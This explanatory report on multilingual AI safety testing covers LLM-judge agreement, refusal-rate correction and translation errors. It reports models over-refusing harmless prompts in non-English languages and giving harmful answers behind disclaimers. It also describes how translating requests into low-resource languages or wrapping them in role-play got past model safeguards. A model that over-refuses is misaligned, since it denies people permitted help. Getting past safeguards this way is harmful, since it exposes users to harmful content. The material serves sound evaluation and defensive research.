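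Many testers use an LLM judge without checking it in the languages it grades. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used such judges. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one of the languages it graded. Eight papers reported no check of the judge, and three of those covered low-resource languages. Even a reported check may not help much. One team built a judge for conversations in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English, where judges are usually most reliable.

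### Where the judge and the human graders disagreed

Vij and colleagues describe a joint test of two models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, that also compared an LLM judge with human graders. The testers gave each model up to 699 prompts per language. An unnamed third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Human annotators then answered the same two questions.

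The judge and the annotators disagreed in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In Cantonese, English, Malay and Swahili, the figure was 5% or less.

This ranking is a poor guide to how well the judge reads each language. The Cantonese and Farsi tests left out attempts to bypass safeguards, which caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where they were tested. The models also often replied in English, which accounted for 62% of outputs in the largest Japanese test set and more than 75% of one model's answers to the Telugu prompts. The Japanese and Telugu figures therefore partly measure how well the judge graded English.

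The judge and the human graders disagreed most often over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model explained what the test would require and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human grader rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to encourage the test. In a Telugu case, the model gave step-by-step help with an unauthorised deepfake advertisement, and the judge accepted the answer because it ended with a short section on ethics.

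Some of these disagreements may come from unclear rules. The Cantonese annotator found an answer that explained how to make fake videos of a public figure, with a disclaimer attached. It was acceptable under the guidelines, but the annotator thought this was questionable. A tester should settle such cases before grading starts, or the judge and the human graders will apply different standards.

Other errors varied by language. In Farsi, the judge missed refusals that did not come at the start of the answer. In Swahili, it labelled more answers as refusals than the human graders did, although it missed some obvious ones. In French, it approved the answer described earlier that revealed a password while claiming to protect it. The judge and the annotators agreed on the acceptability of French answers in 97% of cases, but disagreed on refusals in 8% of cases in two of the three test sets, which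 is why testers should report each label separately.

Japan's team published full counts for 400 prompts, which show how much the judge missed:

| Human label | Model 1 | Judge agreed | Model 2 | Judge agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 152 | 67 (44%) | 224 | 150 (67%) |
| Unacceptable answer | 81 | 41 (51%) | 30 | 11 (37%) |

The judge alone would have put the share of unacceptable answers at about 10% for Model 1, compared with 20% from human grading, and at about 3% for Model 2, compared with 7.5%.

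In these counts, the human graders never overruled the judge when it marked an answer as a refusal or unacceptable. But they could see the judge's verdict while they graded, which may have made them less willing to disagree. Japan's team recommends hiding the verdict in future. The tests date from February 2025 or earlier, so a current judge may miss less.

### Agreement that chance could produce

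High agreement can mean very little when almost every answer has the same label. If two graders each labelled 95% of answers "safe" at random, they would agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If these two graders agreed 95% of the time, their kappa would be only 0.47.

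For *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, 18 bilingual annotators graded 3,000 answers that GPT-4o had also graded. The labels were "safe", "unsafe", "refusal" and "ambiguous", and the average kappa was 0.64. It rose to 0.67 when near misses, such as "ambiguous" against "unsafe", counted as partial agreement. The paper concludes that many disagreements were over borderline cases, but such a small rise is weak evidence.

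Graders usually agree more when they have fewer labels to choose from. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi for a choice between "safe" and "unsafe", higher than on its more detailed scale. But with only two labels, a clear refusal and a meaningless answer can both count as "safe".

A judge can be consistent across languages without being useful, like the FlowJudge guardrail described earlier. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six LLM judges grade the same answers in English and in machine translations into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. One set of 300 answers covered automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, and another set of 56 covered more obvious harms, such as violence.

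On the advice questions, GPT-4o-mini gave every answer the same safety verdict in every language, so it could not separate safe answers from unsafe ones. Command-A's verdicts matched across languages 98.7% of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does, was only 0.09. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts matched 80% of the time, but its alpha was 0.58 because it used both labels more.

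The judges also disagreed with one another. On the safety of the English advice answers, they agreed 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04, meaning their agreement was no better than chance. For the more obvious harms, alpha was 0.60 in English and 0.42 in Telugu. The helpline's answers are advice, so a judge that reliably recognises violent content may still be a poor choice for grading them. A majority vote among several judges would not fix this if they apply different definitions of "safe".

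Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so they could not tell which judge was right. In one example, though, Gemini 2.5 Flash was clearly inconsistent. It called a Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a warning, but called safe the English original, which lacked the same warning. The judge was generally better at assessing what an answer contained than at noticing what was missing.

A helpline answer may be dangerous because it leaves out the dose limit. Asking the judge "Does the answer state the maximum number of doses?" is likely to work better than asking "Is this answer safe?"

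### Grading the original and a translation

Translating answers into English and grading them again can test whether a judge struggles with the original language. Yoon, Park and Ritter did this in *Who Pays More for Safety?* (August 2026), a study of how safety training affects helpfulness. They gave harmless but alarming-sounding prompts to open models and to versions of the same models with their refusal behaviour removed. GPT-5-mini then chose the more helpful answer in each pair.

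The researchers checked 2,700 pairs of answers in Chinese, Korean and Thai by translating them into English with Google's translator and having GPT-5-mini choose between them again. They call this back-translation, but the models had written the answers in those languages, so there was no English original to compare with.

| Language | Safety-trained model preferred, original answers | Safety-trained model preferred, English translations |
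|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 62.8% | 61.6% |
| Korean | 56.0% | 57.1% |
| Thai | 57.2% | 55.6% |

The average scores barely changed, so GPT-5-mini's difficulty in reading Korean or Thai is unlikely to explain the study's overall result. Verdicts on individual pairs changed more. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.78, so one set accounts for about 61% of the variation in the other. Some of the remaining variation may be random.

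The check cannot reveal a bias that GPT-5-mini has in every language, such as a preference for longer answers. Yoon and colleagues looked for this separately by having GPT-5.2 grade some of the original pairs. By both judges' grades, safety training reduced helpfulness more in the three languages than in English. Yoon and colleagues say this gap was fully preserved under GPT-5.2. The order of the languages stayed the same, but the gap shrank from 12.7 to 10.5 percentage points in Korean and from 9.6 to 7.9 in Thai.

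Native speakers also graded about 100 pairs each in English, Korean and Chinese. Their agreement with the judge (kappa) was between 0.63 and 0.66, with no clear drop outside English. No native speakers graded pairs in Thai, which has the least text of the languages in the study.

The result also doesn't mean that translated answers are safe to use for grading refusals. The study compared two answers to a harmless prompt, and the same translator handled both. If the translator made both a little vaguer, the more helpful one would probably still win. A refusal is graded alone, so no similar error in a second answer offsets a mistranslation. If "siwezi" ("I cannot") became "I can", the grade would be wrong.

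The helpline could have its judge grade both the Swahili answer and an English translation, and send the answer to a Swahili speaker if the grades differ. It would also need to send the speaker a sample of answers whose grades match, because the judge could accept a warning followed by harmful advice in both versions.

### Answers that are neither refusals nor harmful

Many answers to harmful requests fit neither category. They may be off topic, nonsensical or based on a misreading of the question. In SomaliBench Eval, described earlier, 30% to 91% of the Somali answers were unclear.

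*Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS 20B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 32B on CompositeHarm, a benchmark of 280 English prompts with translations into five Indian languages. Meta's NLLB translator produced the translations, and students fluent in each language corrected them. Llama 3.3 70B then judged whether each answer was a refusal and, separately, whether it was harmful, but nobody checked its labels.

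The table gives the average results for the three models. The last column is what remains after subtracting the first two figures from 100%:

| Language | Refused | Harmful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 4.7% | 56.0% |
| Hindi | 43.8% | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Marathi | 40.7% | 10.4% | 48.9% |
| Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% | 59.9% |
| Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.0% |
| Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% | 57.5% |

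In Shukla and colleagues' figures, refusals and harmful answers add up to 44.0% in English and 49.9% in Hindi, so English has the larger unclassified share. Its share is also larger than Marathi's and the same as Gujarati's. Yet Shukla and colleagues say that English has a much smaller unclassified share than the Indian languages, and treat the difference as evidence that safety breaks down across languages. They suggest that most of the unclassified English answers were proper refusals or neutral replies, but the judge should already have counted the proper refusals.

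The "neither" figures are minimums, because an answer that refuses and then gives harmful help could count in both of the other columns.

The prompts may explain why the share is so large everywhere. Half came from MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark for models that read both text and images, and Shukla and colleagues report that these prompts mostly produced invented or irrelevant answers. A question written to go with a picture may make little sense without it in any language.

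Harmful answers rose from 4.7% in English to 22.0% in Gujarati, which is better evidence of a safety gap but still depends on an unchecked judge.

The unclassified answers included at least two kinds. In some, the model missed the point of the request. For example, when asked in Kannada about writing a scam email, one model replied with facts about the Kannada language and the silk and sandalwood of Karnataka. In others, the model wrote a harmful answer, but an external filter blocked it. Neither kind exposed the user to harmful content, but the second would have in a service without that filter. Testers should therefore record blocked answers separately.

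Leaving out unclassified answers can also more than double the measured rate of harmful answers. In Gujarati, 22% of all answers were harmful, but they made up half of the answers that received either label. In English, leaving out unclassified answers raises the rate from 4.7% to about 11%. A tester should report the share of all answers in each category, so that readers can see what the harmful-answer rate includes.

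For the helpline, useful extra labels would be "safe and relevant", "off-topic or garbled", "wrong language" and "blocked by a filter". Vij and colleagues added a "not applicable" label during their test for similar reasons. Their Telugu evaluator noted that many answers counted as harmless only because they were unrelated to the question, and asked whether such answers might be more dangerous than they seem. For example, a parent who asks the helpline about an overdose might receive facts about Kenya instead of help.

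### Correcting a refusal rate for judge error

If human graders have checked some of a judge's labels, a tester can estimate the true refusal rate. The calculation needs two figures. Sensitivity is the share of real refusals that the judge recognises. Specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly labels as non-refusals. The rate that the judge reports combines the refusals it recognises with the other answers it mistakes for refusals:

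observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge reports that the helpline's model refuses 87% of harmful requests in English and 80% in Swahili. In this invented example, the judge is also less accurate in Swahili:

| | English | Swahili |
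|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate reported by the judge | 87% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Calculation | 0.84 ÷ 0.95 | 0.75 ÷ 0.85 |
| Corrected refusal rate | 88.4% | 88.2% |

Both corrected rates are about 88%, so the seven-point gap came almost entirely from the judge's errors. Out of 1,000 Swahili answers, about 882 would be refusals. The judge would recognise 794 of them and mistake six other answers for refusals, so it would count 800 refusals in total.

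The corrected rate is only as reliable as the human check behind it. If the Swahili sensitivity of 0.90 came from 100 refusals, the real value could plausibly be between about 0.83 and 0.94. The true refusal rate could then be between about 84% and 97%, even if the specificity were known exactly. The calculation also treats the human labels as correct. It becomes unreliable if the judge does little better than guessing, because the denominator approaches zero.

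Sensitivity measured on one model may not apply to another. In the Japanese test, the judge recognised 44% of Model 1's refusals and labelled 37.5% of Model 2's answers as refusals. Using Model 1's sensitivity to correct Model 2's figure gives a refusal rate of 85%, but the human graders found 56%. The correction was too large because Model 2's refusals were easier for the judge to recognise. The helpline would need a new human check whenever it changed its model, judge or test language.

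The people doing that check should read answers with every label, because reading only those the judge labelled harmful would not reveal the harmful answers it missed. In the Japanese test, all 59 unacceptable answers that the judge missed were among the 531 it had labelled as acceptable non-refusals, so that group deserves the most attention.

A simple random sample may include too few answers of one kind. At a true refusal rate of 88%, a sample of 200 would contain about 24 non-refusals, too few for a precise estimate of specificity. The helpline could instead have Swahili speakers grade extra answers from the smaller group without seeing the judge's labels, then weight each group by its share of all answers.

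## Separating translation errors from weaker safety behaviour

Suppose the helpline's model refuses 95% of the harmful requests in an English test and 75% of their Swahili translations. Even if the grading is sound, the 20-point gap has at least two possible causes. The model may be worse at refusing harmful requests in Swahili, or the translated requests may be milder than the English originals. The helpline would have to change the model in the first case and correct the translations in the second.

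Three comparisons help to tell the causes apart:

| Comparison | If the translation changed the request | If the model is less safe in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Several models answer the same Swahili prompts | Most models refuse the affected prompts less often | Some models refuse about as often as in English |
| A bilingual person puts the Swahili prompts back into English, and the model answers those | The model refuses less often in English too | The model refuses as often as it did the originals |
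| Native speakers rate each translation | The lost refusals are mostly on badly translated prompts | The lost refusals are spread across good translations |

Translation errors can bias a safety test in either direction. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) attributes low harmful-answer rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu to poor translation, which made the models look safer than they were. But a request softened in translation can get past a model's refusals and still get a harmful answer, which makes the model look worse.

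### Splitting a safety gap into parts

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 commercial models on all ten language versions of MultiJail. Most were smaller models, such as GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran each model at up to four levels of randomness in its word choices, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, for 1.9 million answers in total. GPT-5.2 graded the answers, and the researchers sorted them into safe and unsafe.

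They analysed the results with item response theory, a method from exam marking. A pupil may get a question wrong because the pupil is weak or because the question is hard. If pupils sit the exam in different languages, a question may also be harder in one of them. The researchers treated models as pupils and prompts as questions:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with zero becoming 50%.

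| Symbol | Meaning | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in general | Model |
| δ | How much safer or less safe the model is in this language | Model and language |
| β | How hard the English prompt is to answer safely | Prompt |
| γ | How much harder this language makes prompts in general | Language |
| τ | The prompt-specific gap: extra difficulty of this prompt in this language | Prompt and language |
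| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | Prompt |

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. In an invented example, a model has θ = 2 and a prompt has β = 0 and α = 1, so the chance of a safe answer in English is σ(2), or 88%. If Swahili has γ = 0.5 and the model has no Swahili weakness of its own, the chance falls to 82%. If this prompt also has a gap of τ = 1.5 in Swahili, it falls to 50%.

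The formula separates the causes according to which answers get worse. If one model does worse on many Swahili prompts, its δ falls. If many models do worse on one Swahili prompt, that prompt's τ rises, and a mistranslation is one possible reason. But τ covers only what remains after the language-wide effect, γ, so a translator that slightly softened every Swahili prompt would change γ, not τ.

To separate the terms, the researchers needed some prompts that behave alike in every language, and they used a statistical test to choose 40. This step is a weak point because the test can choose prompts that don't behave alike. In simulations where half of the prompts had become harder outside English, 60% of the chosen prompts were affected, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. In simulations with gaps like those in the real data, the share was between about 3% and 27%.

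### What translation quality explains

Zhang and colleagues scored the translations with four automatic metrics and found that better translations had slightly smaller prompt-specific gaps. The correlation was about −0.10, so translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the gap. For the 945 translations that native speakers rated, the correlation was −0.01.

Yet the worst translations did matter. Those rated poor or unintelligible had an average gap of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for those rated good or excellent, and they appeared among the largest gaps more often than expected by chance. But only 40 of the 106 faulty translations were that bad, too few to have much effect on a correlation across all the prompts.

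The 1% may be too low, because the metrics are a noisy measure of quality. Their average correlation with the native speakers' ratings was 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and 0.09 in Chinese. The speakers' ratings avoid that problem, but they measure overall faithfulness, and only one person rated each language.

Some of the largest gaps may come from grading. Three LLM judges disagreed on 17.7% of the answers to the prompts with the 100 largest gaps, and on about 9.8% of the rest. GPT-5.2's grading scale also ran from a clear refusal down to step-by-step harmful help, with no grade for a helpful answer to a harmless question. If a mistranslation made a request harmless, a model might have lost marks for answering it.

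A single prompt about hot-wiring a car accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps, each in a different language. Its Bengali translation was poor, but the Thai version had nearly as large a gap even though its translation scored at least 3 out of 5. The request may be unusually easy for models to recognise as harmful in English.

The same prompt also inflates the paper's finding that the largest gaps cluster in theft and other physical harms. Among the 100 largest gaps, the 18 tagged as theft average 4.02. Without the seven from that prompt, the average falls to about 2.1, lower than for most other kinds of harm.

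### Cultural mismatch

An accurate translation can still test something different from the original. Native speakers found this kind of mismatch, mentioned earlier, in 12 of 30 well-translated prompts with large gaps. One Bengali prompt asked for an American politician's Social Security number, an identifier that some countries don't have. A Thai prompt asked for the home address of a partner at an American investment firm, a request that a Thai reader might not see as dangerous.

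In these cases the translation is accurate, and the model may respond just as safely as before to dangers that local people would recognise. The tester should adapt the prompt or report it separately.

The evidence that cultural mismatch explains the large gaps is weak. With 12 cases out of 30, the true share among such prompts could be from about 25% to 58%. Zhang and colleagues had no comparison group of prompts with small gaps. If those prompts mention American institutions just as often, cultural mismatch would not explain the large gaps. The researchers call it a plausible contributor to the largest gaps.

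Neuwinger and colleagues tested cultural details more directly. They filled the same translated sentences with either generic harmful details or local ones, such as the name of a local group. The two versions drew harmful answers about equally often, but of the requests that drew a harmful answer in at least one version, only 40% to 45% did so in both. Local details therefore seem to affect which requests succeed more than how many succeed.

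### Models that are least safe in English

Of the 61 model configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested, 22 gave unsafe answers most often in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. This count makes the pattern look broader than it is, because configurations of the same model behave alike. When the researchers counted each model once, six of the 16 models were least safe in English.

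The difference was large for Grok, which gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. It was largest for the versions that do not reason before answering, which gave unsafe answers 35.4% of the time in English and 18.8% in Bengali.

Translation alone cannot explain this, because every model received the same prompts and GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. A failure to understand the prompts cannot explain it either. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini to find answers that showed Grok had not understood the language. Without those answers, Grok's unsafe rate was still at least 6 points higher in English than in Bengali, Swahili or Javanese.

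On a second benchmark, XSafety, English was the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations. This total was similar to the first benchmark's, but the list no longer included eight of the Grok configurations and had eight new GPT ones. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the pattern is not peculiar to Grok. It also means that a model can be least safe in English on one test and not on another.

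Neuwinger and colleagues' results for open models suggest the same thing. Llama 3.3 70B gave harmful answers to 13.0% of the English requests in one test and to an average of 5.3% of the versions in other languages. Gemma 4 31B's rate fell from 6.5% in English to 4.2% in other languages on the first test, but rose from 0.8% to 3.2% on the second. The versions in other languages are not exact translations, because the researchers replaced the harmful details in each request with others of the same type, and this may explain some of the difference.

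### The same prompts, two different failures

Al Sahili and colleagues ran two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on the translated benchmark described earlier. Both models answered the same items in English and 11 other languages. Gemma 3 12B judged the answers against the English originals.

The two models failed in different ways. Llama refused fewer unsafe prompts outside English, and on XSTest's unsafe questions the drop was significant in nine of the 11 languages. Qwen's refusal rate on those questions stayed fairly stable, but its refusal rate on harmless ones rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions did not change significantly in any language.

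The results for Turkish, where Llama did worst, show the contrast:

| Measure | Llama, English | Llama, Turkish | Qwen, English | Qwen, Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe XSTest questions refused | 97.5% | 69.5% | 81.5% | 75.1% |
| Harmful JBB-Behaviors requests refused | 94.0% | 74.0% | 91.0% | 83.0% |
| Harmfulness of answers to StrongREJECT (0 to 100) | 1.5 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 4.0 |

If bad Turkish translations had caused Llama's 28-point fall on XSTest, Qwen should have lost many refusals on the same questions, but it lost only 6.4 points. The comparison is imperfect because Qwen had become more likely to refuse anything in Turkish, which could hide some of the effect of bad translations.

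Prompts that disguise a harmful request, often inside a long role-play, gave the opposite result in some languages. Llama's refusal rate on these prompts was 28 percentage points higher in Bengali than in English, and Qwen's was 41 points higher. When the models did answer, their answers were also less harmful outside English. Al Sahili and colleagues suggest that the models follow such role-plays less competently in other languages. The limit on answer length may also have contributed, because it cut off more of the answers outside English.

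### How much of the fall could translation explain?

Al Sahili and colleagues' figures allow a rough upper bound on the effect of translation in Turkish. In their blind check, 7.1% of the prompts that Gemma labelled harmful in English became benign in Turkish. Assume that Llama would have refused these prompts at its usual English rate, and that it refused none of them in Turkish:

largest fall due to translation = 7.1% × 97.5% ≈ 6.9 points

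fall left over = 28.0 − 6.9 ≈ 21.1 points

On these assumptions, changed labels explain at most a quarter of the fall. To explain all of it, translation would have had to make about 29% of the unsafe XSTest questions harmless (28.0 ÷ 97.5).

The bound is only rough, for several reasons:

- The 7.1% covers four benchmarks together, and XSTest's borderline questions change label more often than blatant requests do. If the true figure for XSTest were 15%, translation could explain about 15 points.
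- Some of the 7.1% is noise from Gemma's own labelling mistakes. Gemma may also have missed some real changes.
- A softened prompt can still count as harmful and yet draw fewer refusals. The calculation leaves out this effect, which could raise translation's share.
- Gemma also decided which answers were refusals. If it overlooked refusals in Turkish, the 28-point fall is itself too large.

The remaining 21 points therefore include grading errors, softened wording and any trouble Llama had understanding Turkish, as well as any weaker safety behaviour. Turkish speakers could help separate these causes by reading the 50 or 60 unsafe questions that Llama refused only in English, along with its answers.

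### Evidence that the harmful request got through

A stricter model's refusals can also show how many translated requests are still recognisably harmful. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* reports refusals by three small open models in 23 languages. On the same harmful Swahili prompts, Qwen2.5 7B refused 22.9%, Llama 3.1 8B refused 38.6%, and Gemma 2 9B refused 86.2%. Gemma refused only 1.0% of the harmless Swahili prompts, so it was not refusing everything.

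If Gemma could recognise 86% of the Swahili requests as harmful, translation can have made at most about 14% of them harmless. Llama's refusal rate in Swahili was 45 points below its average for ten high-resource languages, so lost harmful meaning could explain less than a third of that gap. The 14% limit may be a little too low, because the LLM judge sometimes counted other answers as refusals. The method also needs a model that rarely refuses harmless requests. Gemma refused 30.4% of harmless requests in Yoruba, so its refusals there are much weaker evidence that the translations kept their harmful meaning.

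The researchers also used prompts in the ten high-resource languages to work out how a model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless requests. They used that difference to give every prompt a harmfulness score. In most of the 23 languages, including some where the model seldom refused, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had at least an 85% chance of scoring higher than a harmless one. Strengthening the harmfulness signal while the model answered restored many refusals.

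So the models had often detected the harm without acting on it, and a request lost in translation could not explain that. But harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, and translations that softened the prompts could be part of the reason.

Models also differ in how they organise safety internally. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, studied slightly different signals in the same three models. In Llama and Qwen, the signals linked to harmful answers overlapped strongly with those marking the prompt's language, while in Gemma they were largely separate. When the researchers suppressed the harm signals in Hindi, all three models gave fewer harmful answers, but Llama and Qwen also wrote less of their answers in Hindi. The results cannot explain why the models differ, but they give a reason to expect that safety training in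 one language will carry over better in some models than in others.

### Correcting the older claims

Early studies described a broad failure of safeguards in low-resource languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* summarises two of them. Yong, Menghini and Bach reported in 2023 that translating unsafe prompts into these languages raised a widely used model's safeguard failure rate from under 1% to 79%. Deng and colleagues, who built MultiJail, found in 2024 that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to draw harmful content as those in high-resource languages.

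Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Language Barrier* that 35% of GPT-4's answers in low-resource languages were harmful, compared with 1% in high-resource ones. The 35% is hard to reconcile with the paper's table, where the nine low-resource languages average 30%. That average excludes irrelevant answers, which made up about a quarter of the total. With those included, about 22% of the answers were harmful.

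Shen and colleagues used a small version of NLLB-200 to translate both the prompts and the answers, and they acknowledge that its errors may have affected the results. They had no budget for a high-quality human check. The difference between 22% and 1% is large enough that translation errors are unlikely to account for all of it, but it was measured by testing GPT-4 through one translator.

The low-resource gap persists. Zhang and colleagues found that 44% of Javanese prompts and 34% of Swahili prompts were harder to answer safely than in English, even after allowing for the language-wide effect, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Models' answers also varied more between attempts in low-resource languages, so testing each question only once is less reliable there.

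The size of the safety gap between languages depends on the model, as the AfriGuard scores showed, and for some models and tests the gap is reversed. Older claims that treat it as uniform therefore need correcting. A statement such as "models are less safe in Swahili" should include the model, its date, the test, and how many of the Swahili prompts a Swahili speaker has checked.

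## Testing and monitoring a live translation layer

A live helpline has two translators, two guardrails and a model, and its operator needs to know which of them drops a dose limit or a warning. The operator can find out by sending test messages through the system and reading the text after each step.

### Building paired probes

A probe is a test message whose correct handling the tester knows in advance. A paired probe is two messages that differ in one safety element. These constructed pairs would suit the helpline:

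| Element | First version | Second version | Translation tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The child has drunk something since last night | The child has not drunk anything since last night | Swahili into English |
| Dose | Give one teaspoon | Give one tablespoon | English into Swahili |
| Certainty | The cause is a virus | The cause is probably a virus | English into Swahili |
| Refusal | I can suggest a dose | I can't suggest a dose | English into Swahili |
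| Urgency | Go to a clinic tomorrow | Go to a clinic at once | English into Swahili |

Paired probes reveal failures that single probes can miss. A translator that always wrote "has not drunk" would pass every unpaired probe about a child who had stopped drinking, but it would fail every pair, because a pair passes only if both versions keep their meaning.

A program can catch some failures without any knowledge of Swahili by checking whether two different inputs produce the same output. For example, if "teaspoon" and "tablespoon" both become "kijiko" ("spoon"), the translation has lost the difference. Different outputs don't prove that the translation is right, so a Swahili speaker still has to read them. The ACES test of quality metrics also relies on such contrasts, but it uses errors planted by researchers, while this check looks for errors the translator makes.

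Some pairs should differ only in ways that shouldn't affect the advice. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, made eight kinds of change to translated COVID-19 guidance and classed five as minor, including misspellings, synonyms and a different word order. The helpline could use similar changes as controls. If its advice changes when a parent misspells "fever", the system is unstable, and a changed answer to a negation pair is weaker evidence that the negation caused it.

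The researchers also classed changes of intensity, such as "small" to "very small", as minor. That would be a mistake for the helpline, because the difference between "hot" and "very hot" may determine whether a child goes to a clinic.

Swahili speakers who know how parents text should write the incoming messages, with the usual dialect words and abbreviations. Each English pair should start from an answer the model has actually given, with one element changed.

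### Testing each stage and then the whole chain

The helpline would run the test in five steps:

1. Give the inbound translator the Swahili pairs, and have a Swahili speaker check the English.
2. Give the input guardrail and the model a correct human translation of the same pairs. This shows how they behave when translation has lost nothing.
3. Give the output guardrail English answers with an element removed, such as the dose limit, and see whether it objects.
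4. Give the outbound translator the English pairs. Before seeing the English, a Swahili speaker says what the parent should do and how certain each claim sounds.
5. Send the Swahili pairs through the whole system and save the text after every step.

In this constructed example, the negation pair goes through the whole system:

| Step | Child has not drunk | Child has drunk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
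| Inbound translation | "She has not drunk anything since last night." | "She has drunk something since last night." | Negation kept |
| Model's answer | "Go to a clinic at once." | "Keep offering her drinks." | Advice differs correctly |
| Outbound translation | "Nenda kliniki mara moja." | "Endelea kumpa vinywaji." | Urgency unclear |

The fault is in the last step. Because "mara moja" can also mean "one time", a parent could read the first answer as advice to visit a clinic once. The helpline could repeat the test after instructing the model to write "now" instead of "at once". For each failure, the tester should record the step, the element, and whether the system dropped, reversed, weakened, strengthened or invented it.

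The stage tests and the full test can give different results. Suppose the inbound translator drops the negation, but the model warns every parent about dehydration anyway. The full test passes despite a fault that could matter in the next message. A stage test can also pass when the full test fails. A Swahili speaker may accept an English translation that leaves a local medicine name untranslated, but the model may not recognise the name and may ignore it.

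Language models can also give different answers to the same message, so the tester should run each pair several times and count the pair as a failure if any run fails. Repeated runs don't count as extra probes in the calculations below.

### How small losses combine

Suppose the inbound translator loses a safety element in 2% of exchanges and the outbound translator does so in 3%. If the losses are independent, the share of exchanges with at least one loss is:

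1 − (0.98 × 0.97) = 0.0494, or about 4.9%

Out of 1,000 exchanges, the inbound translator damages 20. The outbound translator damages 3% of the other 980, or about 29, which makes about 49 in total.

Inbound and outbound losses may not be independent, since a message full of dialect words may cause trouble in both directions. But the total must lie between 3%, if every inbound loss occurs in an exchange that the outbound translator also damages, and 5%, if none does. Assuming independence therefore makes little difference at these rates.

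Adding more steps has a larger effect. If the helpline took voice calls, and speech recognition lost an element in 4% of them and speech synthesis in 1%, the total would rise to 9.7%:

1 − (0.96 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99) = 0.097

Longer answers also raise the risk, as the Seattle discharge instructions showed. If the translator has an independent 3% chance of losing each of the three safety elements in the helpline's answer, 8.7% of such answers will lose at least one.

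By the same arithmetic, a checker that caught 60% of the outbound losses would cut them from 3% to 1.2%, and the text service's total from 4.9% to 3.2%. Most of the remaining losses would be inbound, so the helpline should work on those next.

### How many probes are enough

A translation layer can pass every test and still sometimes fail. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent probes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a true rate of 1% and 300 probes, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So 300 probes without a failure make a rate much above 1% unlikely, but a rate of about 1% is still possible. When no probe fails, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3 ÷ *n*.

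| Failure rate to rule out | Probes needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

A tester who sees one failure needs about 473 probes to rule out a failure rate of 1%, compared with 299 if there are no failures.

The probes must also be independent. A tester could make 300 probes by writing 30 sentences and putting ten medicine names into each. But if the sentence structure causes the failures, the test contains only about 30 independent probes, and finding no failures would still allow a failure rate of up to 9.5%.

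Each element needs 300 pairs per language and direction. Covering five elements in both directions for Swahili would therefore take 3,000 pairs, or 6,000 texts. A reader who spent 30 seconds on each text would need 50 hours. That is feasible for one language, but a service with ten languages would probably have to start with the elements whose mistranslation could do the most harm.

### What automatic checks detect and miss

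Nobody can read every live answer, so operators also use automatic checks. Each kind has its own blind spots:

| Check | What it detects well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Quality estimation | Garbled or incomplete translations | One wrong word in a fluent sentence |
| Back-translation | Changes that are still visible in the English | Ambiguous words that return to their intended meaning |
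| Questions about the text | Missing or altered facts | Changes of intensity, and anything no question covers |
| Language model that looks for critical errors | Obvious errors, such as ones researchers planted | Subtler changes of meaning |

#### Quality estimation and back-translation

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) compared the first two checks in a study of 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians read 28 sentences from real emergency-department instructions alongside Google's Chinese translations, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient. One group also saw a quality-estimation label, and the other saw a back-translation.

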